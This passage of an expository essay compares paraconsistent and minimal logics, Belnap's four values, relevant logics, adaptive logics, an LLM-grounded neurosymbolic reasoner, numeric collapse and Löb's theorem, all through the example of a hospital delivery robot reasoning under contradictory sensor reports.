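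N also fails in the most dangerous case, when the robot has seen somebody in the corridor and so believes P as well as D. From these two beliefs, it can prove that D and P are equivalent. The law of N then makes "not D" and "not P" equivalent. The robot also believes "not D", so it infers "not P" and goes at full speed. If it had no belief about P, it could not infer "not P" and would stay slow.

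*A Study of Subminimal Logics of Negation and their Modal Companions* (2020) examines the whole range of logics between N and minimal logic, a range that Colacito and colleagues expected to be infinite. Every logic in this range includes the law of N, so the robot that has seen somebody still infers that nobody is there.

To avoid this, the law must apply only to equivalences that logic alone can prove. D and P are equivalent given the robot's beliefs, but logic alone can't prove this, so the restricted law gives no conclusion about "not P". Avron and Zamansky restrict contraposition in the same way in *A Paraconsistent View on B and S5*, and the result is a well-known logic of possibility and necessity.

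The restriction blocks a useful inference. The robot can no longer use contraposition on "C implies M", because that is one of its beliefs and not a theorem of logic. So when it finds that it cannot move, it cannot conclude that the battery is flat.

### Stricter definitions of paraconsistency

Because of negative explosion, some logicians deny that minimal logic is paraconsistent in a useful sense. In *A Taxonomy of C-systems* (2001), Walter Carnielli and João Marcos call a logic *partially explosive* if a contradiction entails every statement of a certain form, including some that are not theorems. Minimal logic is their standard example, since a contradiction in it entails every statement of the form "not B". They call it paraconsistent only in a broad sense and reserve *boldly paraconsistent* for logics that are not partially explosive.

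Carnielli and Marcos report a near-consensus that an interesting paraconsistent logic should be bold. One practical reason for this preference is that a partial explosion was enough to make the robot in the corridor go at full speed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the broad definition. The difference between the definitions can cause confusion. For example, Avron and Zamansky state that a logic equivalent to minimal logic with Peirce's law added is not paraconsistent. It is paraconsistent under the broad definition, because Peirce's law does not restore explosion. Their statement is correct only if negative explosion also disqualifies a logic.

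Basu and Roy, in *Generalized explosion principles* (2023), explain why such disagreements arise. Several forms of explosion are equivalent in classical logic but not in weaker logics, so a logic can be paraconsistent in one sense and not in another. One form requires a single statement that entails everything. Minimal logic has no such statement. For any statement, we can make a letter that does not occur in it false and make ⊥ and all other letters true. The statement is then true and the letter false, so the statement does not entail the letter.

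Minimal logic therefore passes both this test and the ordinary one, and fails only the bold one. An engineer who chooses a logic because it is called paraconsistent still has to check which conclusions follow from a contradiction in that logic.

### The defence of minimal negation

A defender of minimal logic can reply that negative explosion is harmless once "not" is read correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Negation* describes an account that Dov Gabbay published in 1988, in which some statements are chosen as unwanted and "not A" follows from a set of beliefs exactly when adding A makes it possible to derive an unwanted statement. If there is one unwanted statement, and it need not entail everything, this account leads to minimal negation.

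For the robot, let the unwanted statement be that its records disagree. "Not P" then means that if somebody is in the corridor, the robot's records disagree. This is true whether or not anybody is there, because the records do disagree, so it does not imply that the corridor is empty. On this reading, negative explosion is as harmless as the fact that a true statement remains true whatever else one assumes.

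The fault then lies in the rule "not P implies G". No engineer would want a robot to speed up because, if somebody is present, the records disagree. The rule was supposed to mean that an empty corridor permits full speed, and minimal negation cannot express this once the records disagree. The defence gives "not" a coherent meaning, but one that is unsuitable for the conditions of many rules.

Odintsov defends giving up explosion on other grounds. He adds "not not (⊥ implies A)" to minimal logic and obtains a logic that still lacks explosion but derives exactly the same negated conclusions as intuitionistic logic from any set of premises. He takes results like this to support the view that dropping explosion loses essentially nothing and opens up new possibilities. But the same result counts against dropping explosion as a remedy, because if the negated conclusions are the same with and without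 it, dropping it gives no protection against false negated conclusions.

### An agent that never acts on a negation

Following this defence, a designer could build an agent whose actions each require a positive conclusion and never depend on a negation. Each of the agent's beliefs would be either positive or the negation of something. The negated beliefs would then add no positive conclusions, as with the fire alarm, so contradictions involving them could not trigger an action.

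To build such an agent, an engineer has to replace every negated condition with a positive finding. For the corridor, this means using "K implies G". The same method would let the robot find its parcel without disjunctive syllogism. If the parcel is on one of two shelves, a rule can send the robot to shelf 2 when it has found shelf 1 empty. With ten shelves, the engineer needs ten such rules, each requiring that the robot has found the other nine empty.

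The replacement theorem also lets the engineer check the design without finding an actual contradiction. The engineer replaces ⊥ with ⊤ in all the agent's beliefs and simplifies the result. Every positive conclusion the agent can reach follows from what remains, whether or not its beliefs are consistent, because that half of the proof did not assume a contradiction. If the bare command "go at full speed" remains, some rule needs rewriting.

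The replacement takes one pass through the beliefs, but working out everything that follows from the result can take much longer. Bílková and Colacito prove that deciding what is provable in each of their four logics is PSPACE-complete. Every known method for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

Another drawback of the design is that an agent that waits for positive findings does less when its sensors fail. That is safe if it only means driving slowly, but not if it means failing to raise an alarm when a patient is not breathing. For that task, the agent needs a sensor that positively reports the lack of breath, and it must treat a missing signal from that sensor as a fault.

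Positive findings can also conflict. A sweep may have found the corridor clear a minute before somebody walked in, so the robot believes both K and P. The engineer can store "not (K and P)", which together with those beliefs yields ⊥ and alerts a monitoring program. But G still follows from K, because in minimal logic no added belief can cancel a conclusion. The robot therefore needs a procedure, outside the logic, to discard old findings or rank "stop" above "go at full speed".

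People give instructions with "unless" and "if not", and a learning system may acquire rules of the same form. Each such instruction or rule must be translated before the agent stores it, and missing even one can bring the problem back.

Most of this design's safety comes from restricting the agent's beliefs. Positive beliefs alone never entail ⊥, even in intuitionistic logic, so an agent that stored nothing else could keep explosion and reach the same positive conclusions. Minimal logic lets the agent also store negations such as "not D", and use them to detect faults, without putting its actions at risk.

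Another design replaces the single constant ⊥ with an absurdity that depends on the statement negated. Odintsov's book *Constructive negations and paraconsistency* (2008) shows that many paraconsistent negations can be defined this way. The robot could have one absurdity per subject, so that "not D" means that D implies a door fault, and "not P" means that P implies a corridor fault. The contradictory door reports then imply a door fault. It follows that P implies a door fault, but not that P implies a corridor fault, so the robot does not infer "not P" and does not speed up.

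This, too, weakens contraposition. If the robot cannot move, then M implies a motor fault, and from "C implies M" the robot can infer that C implies a motor fault. To conclude "not C", it needs C to imply a battery fault, so the engineer would have to add a rule that a motor fault implies a battery fault. With that rule, a contradiction about the motor also makes the robot believe that the battery is flat. Each such rule restores some diagnostic reasoning but also lets contradictions spread further.

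## Logics that protect negated statements as well

Giving each subject its own absurdity keeps the contradiction about the door from affecting conclusions about the corridor. Other logicians have changed the rules for "not", "or" or "implies" more deeply, so that a contradiction entails neither arbitrary statements nor arbitrary negations. Such a logic has to block the argument from D and "not D" to "not T", which uses contraposition, modus ponens and *weakening*, the step from D to "T implies D". Like minimal logic, its main rivals all lack disjunctive syllogism, but they differ in whether they drop weakening, contraposition or modus ponens.

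### Belnap's computer

In 1977 the American logician Nuel Belnap asked how a computer should reason when its sources conflict. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) describes the machine he had in mind as a "question-answering system", which deduces its answers from a database. The machine has to respond sensibly both when its sources contradict each other on a topic and when they leave the topic out.

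Belnap proposed recording, for each statement, whether any source has asserted it and whether any source has denied it. This gives four values.

| Value | Has a source asserted it? | Has a source denied it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| true ("told true") | yes | no | C, the battery is charged |
| false ("told false") | no | yes | the parcel is on shelf 1 |
| both | yes | yes | D, the east door is open |
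| neither | no | no | T, the ward is on fire |

A statement with the value "both" is a *glut*, and one with the value "neither" is a *gap*.

Asserting "not A" amounts to denying A, and denying "not A" amounts to asserting A. "A and B" counts as asserted when both parts are, and as denied when at least one part is. "A or B" counts as asserted when at least one part is, and as denied when both parts are. These are the classical conditions for truth and falsity, but, as *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) points out, the logic treats the two independently. "Not" therefore swaps true and false and leaves the other two values alone. The tables for "and" and "or" are:

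| A and B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **A both** | both | both | false | false |
| **A neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true | true |
| **A both** | true | both | true | both |
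| **A neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | both | neither | false |

A statement is *accepted* if its value is "true" or "both". Premises entail a conclusion if every assignment of values that makes all the premises accepted also makes the conclusion accepted. The resulting logic is *first-degree entailment*, or FDE. J. Michael Dunn had worked out its semantics in his 1966 dissertation. If D has the value "both" and T has the value "neither", the robot accepts D and "not D" but neither T nor "not T", so explosion and negative explosion fail.

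### The robot's beliefs in first-degree entailment

FDE has no sign for "implies", so we have to write "A implies B" as its classical equivalent, "not A or B". The rule "not P implies G" becomes "P or G", since two negations cancel. Let D be both true and false, let C, M and P be true, and let G and T be false.

| Belief | Written in FDE | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D | D | both |
| not D | not D | both |
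| C | C | true |
| C implies M | not C or M | true |
| not P implies G | P or G | true |

The robot accepts all five beliefs, but T, "not P" and G are false in this assignment, so none of the three follows from the beliefs. Changing T to true shows that "not T" doesn't follow either. P is true in the assignment, so the result still holds after the robot sees somebody in the corridor. With the same beliefs, a robot that uses minimal logic goes down the corridor at full speed.

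M does not follow either, which is a serious drawback. If C is both true and false and M is only false, then "not C or M" is also both, so the robot accepts C and "not C or M" without accepting M. No source has denied that the battery is charged, but a valid inference in FDE must hold even if one does. For the same reason, the robot cannot find its parcel by elimination. It cannot even go at full speed after a sensor has reported the corridor empty, because G does not follow from "P or G" and "not P", so the rule written this way is safe only because the robot can never use it.

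A better option is to treat rules as instructions. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* recounts Stuart Shapiro and Mitchell Wand's 1976 suggestion that an implication in a question-answering system should also serve as a useful rule of inference. The robot would then add M to its accepted statements whenever it accepts C, and add G only when some source has denied P. The conflicting reports about the door include a denial of D but not of P, so the robot stays slow. Here a denial of P serves the same purpose as K, the positive report that the corridor is clear.

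This protection does not cover contradictions about the corridor itself. If one sensor reports a person there and another reports nobody, P is both true and false, so the robot accepts "not P" and speeds up.

### Objections to the four values

*On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* objects that Belnap's values confuse truth with states of information. Either somebody is in the corridor or nobody is, and "neither" describes only what the robot has been told. Yet the tables compute the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts, as though these were truth values. If no source has mentioned P, "P or not P" therefore also has the value "neither", and the robot cannot answer a question whose answer is yes whether or not P is true.

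Gluts and gaps also combine oddly. If D is both true and false and P is neither, "D or P" is simply true, because denying it would require denying both parts and nobody has denied P. A program that trusted every statement with the value true would trust "D or P", although its only support is a disputed report about a door. Belnap's defender can reply that the tables only determine what follows from the reports, and "D or P" does follow from D. That is a fair defence of the tables as a test of entailment, but it means an agent should not use a compound statement's value to judge how far to trust it.

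Belnap also assumed a single computer whose sources only assert or deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* considers a server that receives reports from several such computers. One may report that a statement is true only, and another that it is both true and false. Recording these two reports as "both" would lose information, so the server needs a value for every combination of Belnap's four values, 16 in all. A computer that collects reports from such servers needs 65,536. The logic remains first-degree entailment however many layers of computers are added. A hospital with a fleet of robots could therefore keep the same rules of inference.

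### LP, which has gluts but no gaps

In 1979 the philosopher Graham Priest published the logic of paradox (LP). It uses Belnap's tables without the value "neither", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* explains, and again accepts statements that are true or both. Because every statement now has at least one of the two classical values, LP proves every theorem of classical logic, including "P or not P" and "not (A and not A)". FDE has no theorems, because any statement has the value "neither" when all its letters do.

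The assignment that protected the robot in FDE contained no gaps, so it also works in LP, where the robot's beliefs do not entail T, "not P", or G. In the argument for negative explosion, weakening and contraposition both hold if "A implies B" means "not A or B", because "not T or D" follows from D and contraposition only reorders it. The argument fails at modus ponens because D is both true and false, so "not D" and "not D implies not T" are both accepted even when "not T" is false.

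LP thus keeps every classical theorem and still blocks explosion, because it differs from classical logic only in what follows from premises. But the theorems do little to help the robot reason from its beliefs. For example, "If C, and C implies M, then M" is a theorem of LP, yet the robot cannot infer M from C and "C implies M".

Priest takes the liar sentence to be both true and false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that LP's values can instead stand for what someone is committed to believing.

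### Relevant logics

Another objection to explosion is that its premises can be irrelevant to its conclusion, as when contradictory beliefs about a door imply that there is a fire. *Relevant logics* require a connection between the two, so "A implies B" can be a theorem only if A and B share at least one letter. The Russian logician Ivan Orlov gave axioms for the best-known relevant logic, R, in 1929, but his work had no influence at the time. Alan Ross Anderson and Belnap developed relevant logics in the United States from the late 1950s. FDE is the part of R that covers implications between statements that contain no implications themselves.

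The shared-letter requirement rules out both kinds of explosion, because "D and not D" shares no letter with T or "not T" and so cannot imply either. Relevant logics drop weakening, one of the three rules behind negative explosion. Without it, the robot can conclude "T implies D" by conditional proof only if it used the assumption T to derive D, which it did not do here.

R serves the robot better than FDE because it has its own "implies" that obeys modus ponens, so M follows from C and "C implies M". R also keeps contraposition, so a robot that cannot move can infer that its battery is flat. The dangerous conclusions still do not follow, which can be checked using LP's three values, ranked from lowest to highest as "false", "both" and "true". "A implies B" is "false" if B ranks below A, "both" if A and B each have the value "both", and "true" otherwise. Every theorem of R is accepted under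 these tables, and modus ponens never leads from accepted statements to one that is not accepted. The assignment used for FDE again makes all five beliefs accepted and T, "not P" and G false.

R still lacks disjunctive syllogism, so the robot cannot find its parcel. R is also hard to automate. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1984 that no algorithm can decide which statements are provable in R, even if the statements don't use "all" or "some". Minimal logic has such an algorithm for these statements, though it may be slow.

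### Logics without contraposition

N4, a logic that goes back to David Nelson, drops contraposition instead. It has the same rules for "and", "or" and "implies" as minimal logic, but "not A" no longer means "A implies ⊥". Four equivalences govern negation:

- "Not not A" is equivalent to A.
- "Not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B".
- "Not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B".
- "Not (A implies B)" is equivalent to "A and not B".

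With these equivalences we can push every negation inwards until it applies to a single letter. Each negated letter then behaves like a new letter. If we write D* for "not D" and P* for "not P", the robot's beliefs become D, D*, C, "C implies M" and "P* implies G". These are all positive statements, and no rule connects D with D*. If P*, G and T are false and the other letters are true, every belief is true under the ordinary truth tables, so none of those three follows from the beliefs. M follows from C and "C implies M" by modus ponens.

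Adding double negation elimination to minimal logic restores explosion. N4 has double negation elimination without explosion because "not not T" no longer follows from a contradiction. In N4, the robot cannot refute a statement by deriving a contradiction from it. It needs a belief that supplies the negation, which is sensible for "nobody is in the corridor" but inconvenient for fault diagnosis. From "C implies M" and the discovery that it cannot move, the robot can no longer infer that the battery is flat. An engineer would have to add "not M implies not C" as a separate rule.

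The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa reached a similar position starting from classical logic. His system C1, from the early 1960s, keeps double negation elimination and everything that classical logic proves without negation. C1 must also lack contraposition. Because it has weakening and modus ponens, adding contraposition would give it negative explosion. The door reports would then yield "not not T", which double negation elimination would turn into T.

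| Logic | Weakening | Contraposition | Modus ponens | Disjunctive syllogism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal logic | yes | yes | yes | no |
| FDE and LP, with "not A or B" for "implies" | yes | yes | no | no |
| R | no | yes | yes | no |
| N4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| C1 | yes | no | yes | only for statements marked consistent |

Of the logics compared here, only minimal logic combines weakening, contraposition and modus ponens, and only it has negative explosion. For an agent that mostly applies rules from conditions to actions, N4 loses the least. An agent that mostly diagnoses faults has more reason to choose R, because it needs contraposition, which N4 lacks. An agent using either N4 or R cannot search by elimination.

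### Marking statements as consistent

The entry for C1 in the last column reflects a repair by da Costa, who added a way to express, inside the logic, that a particular statement behaves consistently. Logics that can express this are called *logics of formal inconsistency*. In them, A and "not A" do not entail every statement, but A, "not A" and "A is consistent" together do.

This restricted explosion lets the robot find the parcel. Suppose the robot believes "shelf 1 or shelf 2", "not shelf 1" and "'shelf 1' is consistent", and reasons by cases. The shelf 2 case gives "shelf 2" immediately. In the shelf 1 case, "shelf 1", "not shelf 1" and the mark entail everything, including "shelf 2". So "shelf 2" follows in both cases. The robot has not marked D as consistent, so the door reports still do not entail T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general principle that any classical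 inference becomes available again once the agent adds enough marks to its premises.

In C1 the mark on A is the statement "not (A and not A)". The law of non-contradiction therefore cannot be a theorem of C1, because every statement would then be marked and explosion would return in full. Minimal logic can prove the law for every A because the law does not have that effect there.

Marking statements as consistent also helps when the robot's two sensors disagree about whether a person is in the corridor (P). An engineer can change the robot's rule to "if P is consistent and P is false, go at full speed". The robot then accepts "not P" from one sensor but has no reason to accept that P is consistent, so it stays slow. *On a four-valued logic of formal inconsistency and formal underterminedness* (2022) builds a logic of this kind on Belnap's four values.

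It is difficult to decide which statements to mark as consistent. If an engineer marks P as consistent in advance and the sensors then give conflicting reports about P, the robot's beliefs entail every statement. A wrong mark therefore does more damage than an ordinary false belief. The robot could instead mark P only after checking that its sources agree about it, but a later report may conflict with the earlier ones. None of the logics described so far lets the robot withdraw a conclusion when it gains new beliefs.

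### Adaptive logics

*Adaptive logics*, which the logician Diderik Batens pioneered, let a reasoner withdraw conclusions. The reasoner treats every statement as consistent until it derives a contradiction involving that statement. An adaptive logic consists of a basic logic, such as LP, whose rules always apply; a list of abnormalities, usually contradictions of the form "A and not A"; and a strategy for deciding which conclusions to withdraw when an abnormality appears.

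Suppose a camera reports that the parcel is not on shelf 1, while a delivery log contains the entry "the parcel is on shelf 1 and is heavy". The robot has not yet looked closely at the log when it starts to reason:

| Line | Statement | Source | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shelf 1 or shelf 2 | belief | none |
| 2 | not shelf 1 | camera | none |
| 3 | shelf 1 and heavy | log | none |
| 4 | shelf 2 | lines 1 and 2, disjunctive syllogism | "shelf 1" is not contradictory |
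| 5 | shelf 1 | line 3 | none |
| 6 | shelf 1 and not shelf 1 | lines 5 and 2 | none |

At line 4 the robot can conclude that the parcel is on shelf 2. Line 6 violates the condition on line 4, so the robot withdraws that conclusion. It does so because it has worked out more of what its existing beliefs entail, not because it has acquired a new belief.

Without the log entry, line 4 would stand. The contradiction about the door would not affect it, because its condition mentions only shelf 1. William of Soissons's proof fails, because the robot may infer T from "D or T" and "not D" only if D is not contradictory, and the door reports violate that condition immediately. An adaptive logic based on LP therefore lets the robot find its parcel without raising a fire alarm. It also restores M, provided C is not contradictory, and G when a sensor reports an empty corridor. If another sensor then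 reports somebody there, the robot withdraws G.

The strategy matters when the robot can't tell which statement is at fault. Let R be the statement that the scanner on shelf 1 has registered the parcel, and replace the log entry with R and "not R or shelf 1". Together with "not shelf 1", these imply that either R or "shelf 1" is contradictory, but not which. A cautious strategy treats both as unreliable and withdraws every conclusion that depends on either.

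Adaptive logics come closest of these systems to giving the robot what its engineers want. Their weakness is that the robot has to act on provisional conclusions. A conclusion is final only if no later stage of reasoning can defeat it, and once the language contains "all" and "some", there may be no procedure that confirms every final conclusion. If the robot sets off for shelf 2 after line 4, the mistake results in only a short trip, but withdrawing G is of little use once the robot is halfway down the corridor.

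### A language model as the source

A language model can serve as one of the sources that assert and deny statements to Belnap's computer. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a reasoner that asks a model, in separate prompts, whether it can verify each simple statement and whether it can refute it. The two answers determine which of Belnap's values the statement gets. A statement that the model both verifies and refutes is a glut, and one that it can neither verify nor refute is a gap. A third answer, "undefined", covers failed calls and malformed replies, but it never occurred in their experiments. The reasoner asks each question several times and stores the majority answer, so that a statement's value cannot change during a derivation.

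The reasoner uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, a relative of FDE that also drops disjunction introduction. D does not entail "D or T" in this logic, because T introduces a subject that D does not contain, so William of Soissons's proof fails at its third line as well as its fourth. Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoner's rules remain correct and complete for this logic when a language model supplies the values of simple statements. Their proof works because the rules depend only on how "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers combine values. It does not show that the model's verdicts are right.

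They tested the verdicts on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of the factual question collections GPQA and SimpleQA, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones. Six models judged the pairs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For comparison, the same models also judged each pair with a single question asking whether the answer was true or false. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a judge's score on the correct answers and its score on the incorrect ones, counting both false alarms and misses in each.

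| Larger models | Macro-F1, two questions | Macro-F1, one question | Share of pairs judged, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.699 | 0.633 | 59% |
| SimpleQA | 0.736 | 0.657 | 58% |

Asking two questions raised macro-F1 by about 6 points on average across all models. However, the judge gave no verdict on about 46% of the pairs, because a glut or a gap counts as an abstention, whereas it always gave one when asked a single question. Asking two questions also used about twice as many tokens and took 2.5 to 3 times as long.

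The gain is hard to interpret because the two scores cover different sets of pairs. A judge that skips nearly half the questions will score higher if it tends to skip the hard ones, and the experiment did not compare the method with others that skip as many. Some gluts may also not be contradictions in the model's knowledge, because some of the prompts encouraged one-sidedness. The verification prompt told the model that its goal was not to find fault, and the refutation prompt told it to build a case against the answer. In one breakdown of the SimpleQA results, GPT models produced gluts for 59% of the pairs and Claude models for about 20%. This difference may partly reflect how readily the models argue an assigned side.

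The second test concerned reasoning. Allen and colleagues wrote a knowledge base about medicines with 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs. Some rules were deliberately false, such as "all benzodiazepines are non-addictive". The reasoner inferred 712 statements, among them that Valium is non-addictive, and GPT-4o judged each one. The system found 92 gluts, which are conclusions that the rules supported and GPT-4o refuted. These included the conclusions that 25 opioids are non-addictive and that 11 beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The other inferred statements did not become contradictory. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o.

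This is good evidence that a reasoner can confine contradictions to the statements they concern. Minimal logic could not have produced the same list, because a single refuted conclusion would have entailed the negation of all 940 statements in the knowledge base. The reasoner avoids this as N4 does, by storing the refutation of a statement under a separate, starred name. The test does not show how much better this works in practice than a classical reasoner that repairs its beliefs. Allen and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

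The test also did not involve an agent that acts. "Valium is non-addictive" remains accepted after the model has refuted it, so a rule such as "if a drug is non-addictive, renew the prescription without review" would still apply to Valium. Allen and colleagues suggest that other programs could treat disputed conclusions with caution, but they did not build such a program. A dispensing robot would need a rule that also checks for the refutation, just as the robot in the corridor needs to check whether any sensor has reported a person.

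## How numbers and self-reference bring arbitrary conclusions back

The contradictions considered so far each consisted of a statement and its negation. Beliefs can also conflict when none of them contains "not", most easily when they involve numbers. A logic that limits the effects of contradictions by weakening negation may give no protection against these conflicts.

### Two readings of one distance

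Suppose a robot measures the distance d, in metres, to the nearest obstacle. Its laser reports 3 and its sonar reports 5. If the robot stores both readings as facts about d, it can reason as follows:

1. d = 3. (The laser's report.)
2. d = 5. (The sonar's report.)
3. 3 = 5. (From lines 1 and 2, by substituting equals for equals.)
4. 0 = 1. (From line 3, by subtracting 4 from both sides. Without negative numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 4 is 0.)
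5. 0 = n, for any number n. (From line 4, by multiplying both sides by n.)

All numbers are therefore equal, so every equation follows. These steps use no negation rule and do not involve ⊥. A robot whose arithmetic includes negative numbers and fractions reaches line 4 by subtracting 3 from both sides and dividing by 2.

This does more damage than the contradictory door reports. Suppose the robot has the rule "if d is at least 10, go at full speed". The condition is equivalent to the equation 10 − d = 0, where subtraction again stops at zero, and this equation follows like any other. So the robot speeds up towards an obstacle that both sensors place within 5 metres. Requiring a positive finding before every action does not prevent this, because the two readings and the rule are all positive.

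Heerkens proves that 0 = 1 entails every statement of arithmetic, without using explosion. All equations follow from 0 = 1, and so do the statements built from them. "A and B" follows because both parts do, "A or B" because A does, and "A implies B" because B does. Negated statements also follow, because arithmetic has an axiom that adding 1 to a number never gives 0, so 0 = 1 leads to ⊥. *Arithmetical Characterizations of Two Intuitionistic Logical Principles* (Ichikura, 2026) shows that the result holds even if "not" obeys only the one law of N, the weakest of the negations compared earlier.

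Statements unconnected with numbers still do not follow from a contradiction. For example, T, the statement that the ward is on fire, does not follow. If 0 were the only number, every equation would be true, and the laws of arithmetic would hold if ⊥ were true, but T could still be false.

Few of a real robot's beliefs are so isolated. With the rule "if the temperature is at least 60 degrees, the ward is on fire", T follows. The robot also can't keep numbered objects apart. If it believes that the parcel is on shelf 2, it can conclude that the parcel is on shelf 7 too, because its beliefs imply that 2 = 7. Heerkens finds the same pattern for sets of numbers. 0 = 1 does not imply that a set has any members, but if one number belongs to the set, all numbers do.

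How far the collapse goes depends on which operations the robot has. With only addition, multiplication and the step from each number to the next, 3 = 5 gives 0 = 2 but not 0 = 1. Heerkens shows this with a model that has just two numbers and counts 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A robot limited in this way would confuse 3 metres with 11 but not with 4. If the robot also has a function that gives the previous number, applying it to both sides of 0 = 2 gives 0 = 1. Any useful robot can subtract, so the limitation offers no practical protection.

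Switching to another of the logics described earlier does not help either if that logic lets equals replace equals, as the standard version of LP with equality does. A better remedy is to store the readings as values of two different quantities, "the laser reads 3" and "the sonar reads 5". These do not conflict, but the robot then needs a method outside the logic to estimate d from them.

### Absurdity defined as 0 = 1

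Mathematicians often define "not A" as "A implies 0 = 1". In intuitionistic arithmetic this is equivalent to "A implies ⊥", because 0 = 1 and ⊥ entail each other. In minimal arithmetic 0 = 1 entails ⊥, but ⊥ does not entail 0 = 1. Ichikura proves that second part by taking the ordinary numbers and counting every negated statement as true. All the laws of minimal arithmetic then hold, but 0 = 1 is still false. So if ⊥ is a separate constant, the contradiction about the door does not affect positive statements about distances.

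If an engineer defines ⊥ as 0 = 1, that protection disappears. "The east door is not open" then means "if the east door is open, then 0 = 1". From this and D, the robot can derive 0 = 1, and from 0 = 1 it can derive any statement of arithmetic, including d = 10. Explosion is therefore provable for arithmetic statements, although nobody added it as a rule. The robot still cannot derive T if no belief connects T with a number.

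Friedman (2001), in *Restricted Provability*, points out that the same trick works outside arithmetic. In a language with finitely many basic predicates, one can define absurdity as the statement that all of them hold of everything. For the delivery robot, this could be the conjunction of D, C, M, P, G and T. That conjunction entails T by the ordinary rule for "and", so a contradiction about the door would again imply a fire. Minimal logic therefore protects against this only if ⊥ has no content of its own.

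Keeping ⊥ separate can make some theorems that do not mention negation unprovable. Friedman posted, as a well-known fact, that replacing ⊥ with 1 = 0 turns every theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic into a theorem of minimal arithmetic. The next day he withdrew the claim as "a very interesting error". Intuitionistic arithmetic proves "if x + 1 = 0, then 0 = 1", but minimal arithmetic does not. The complex numbers satisfy every theorem of minimal arithmetic that contains no negation or ⊥, and this statement is false in them when x = −1, because −1 + 1 = 0 but 0 ≠ 1.

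Ichikura avoids this loss by adding symbols for all *primitive recursive functions*, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Subtraction is one of them. With these symbols, minimal and intuitionistic arithmetic prove exactly the same positive statements. An engineer whose robot can subtract therefore has good reason to keep ⊥ separate and loses no positive theorem of arithmetic by doing so.

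### Curry's paradox

Arbitrary conclusions can also come from self-reference, without any conflicting reports. In 1942 the American logician Haskell Curry published a paradox that needs no negation. Let Q be the sentence "If Q is true, then the ward is on fire". Suppose the robot accepts that any sentence is true exactly when what it states is the case. It can then reason:

1. Q is true. (Assumption.)
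2. If Q is true, then T. (From line 1, because this is what Q states.)
3. T. (From lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)
4. If Q is true, then T. (By conditional proof, which removes the assumption in line 1.)
5. Q is true. (From line 4, because line 4 is what Q states.)
6. T. (From lines 4 and 5, by modus ponens.)

Apart from the principle about truth, the argument uses only modus ponens and conditional proof, and minimal logic has both. T could be any statement, so the robot's beliefs are trivial.

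Replacing T with ⊥ turns Q into the liar sentence, "Q is not true", and the same six lines then prove ⊥. In minimal logic, ⊥ implies every negated statement but not every positive one, so dropping explosion limits what follows from the liar sentence but not what follows from Curry's sentence.

The argument uses the assumption in line 1 twice, once to get line 2 and again to get line 3. Logicians call the rule that allows this *contraction*. It lets us infer "A implies B" from "A implies (A implies B)". R, N4 and C1 have contraction and modus ponens, so they cannot block the argument either. LP blocks it if "implies" means "not A or B", because modus ponens then fails.

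The standard response, as Graham Priest explains in Inference (2021), restricts the principle about truth and leaves the logic unchanged. It follows Alfred Tarski in arranging languages in levels, where each level's word "true" applies only to sentences of the level below. The principle therefore doesn't cover Q, which applies "true" to itself. A delivery robot can easily accept this restriction because it has little use for a general theory of truth.

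### Löb's theorem

An agent that reasons about its own proofs faces a related problem. Kurt Gödel showed that numbers can encode statements and proofs, so an agent that knows enough arithmetic can reason about what it can prove. Let □A mean that the agent can prove A. Three facts then hold:

- If the agent proves A, it also proves □A.
- The agent proves that □(A implies B) and □A together give □B.
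- The agent proves that □A implies □□A.

Gödel's method also provides, for any statement A, a sentence L that the agent can prove equivalent to "□L implies A". L resembles Curry's sentence, with "provable" in place of "true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb used such sentences to show that if an agent proves "□A implies A", it also proves A. The proof runs:

1. □A implies A. (Given.)
2. L implies (□L implies A). (From the equivalence.)
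3. □L implies □(□L implies A). (The agent proves line 2, so the first two facts apply.)
4. □L implies (□□L implies □A). (From line 3, by the second fact.)
5. □L implies □A. (From line 4, because □L implies □□L.)
6. □L implies A. (From lines 5 and 1.)
7. L. (From line 6 and the equivalence.)
8. □L. (The agent has just proved L, so the first fact applies.)
9. A. (From lines 6 and 8, by modus ponens.)

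Every step is valid in minimal logic. Lines 3, 4 and 6 chain implications, which requires only modus ponens and conditional proof. Line 5 assumes □L, derives □□L from it, and uses both to reach □A. Lines 7 and 9 are modus ponens, and no line contains ⊥. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) calls this kind of derivation standard. *Theory Loeb*, a computer-checked version, obtains the theorem from Gödel's own proofs by replacing negation with "implies A" throughout.

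The proof also needs the three facts and the sentence L, which require more than logic. Heerkens uses the two-number model to show that minimal arithmetic with only addition, multiplication and the next-number step cannot represent every primitive recursive function. Gödel's usual construction is therefore not available there. Ichikura's stronger arithmetic supplies what is missing. In that arithmetic, the statement "some number encodes a proof of A" contains no negation, and neither do the second and third facts. Intuitionistic arithmetic proves these facts about minimal arithmetic, so by Ichikura's theorem minimal arithmetic proves them too.

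An agent that trusts all its own proofs accepts "□A implies A" for every A. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every A, including that the ward is on fire, that it is not, and that 3 = 5. Rejecting explosion does not prevent this, because the agent proves each conclusion separately rather than deriving it from a contradiction.

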